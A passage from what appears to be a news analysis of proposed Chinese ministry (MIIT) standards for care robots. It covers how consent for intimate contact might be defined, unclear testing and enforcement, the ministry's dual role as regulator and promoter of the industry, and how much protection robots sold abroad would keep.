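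Intimate contact needs a definition too. A care robot should probably ask before washing a resident, but it has no time to ask before catching one who is falling, and a resident with advanced dementia may be unable to give a meaningful answer. A badly worded clause could make the robot hesitate when someone needs immediate help.

MIIT has not explained who would test the robots, whether they would need approval before sale or face spot checks afterwards, or what would happen to robots already in people's homes. General law provides penalties for selling products that fail mandatory standards, but these will deter few companies if inspections are rare. The ministry is also responsible for developing the industry, and may be reluctant to stop sales by companies that China wants to become world leaders.

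It is also unclear how much the rules would affect robots sold abroad. A Chinese manufacturer could easily remove the robot notice and the emotional switch from the software it ships to Europe. It would be less likely to build a separate export body without the stop button or touch sensors that a mechanical standard might require, so foreign buyers could get some of the hardware protections but few of the ethical ones.
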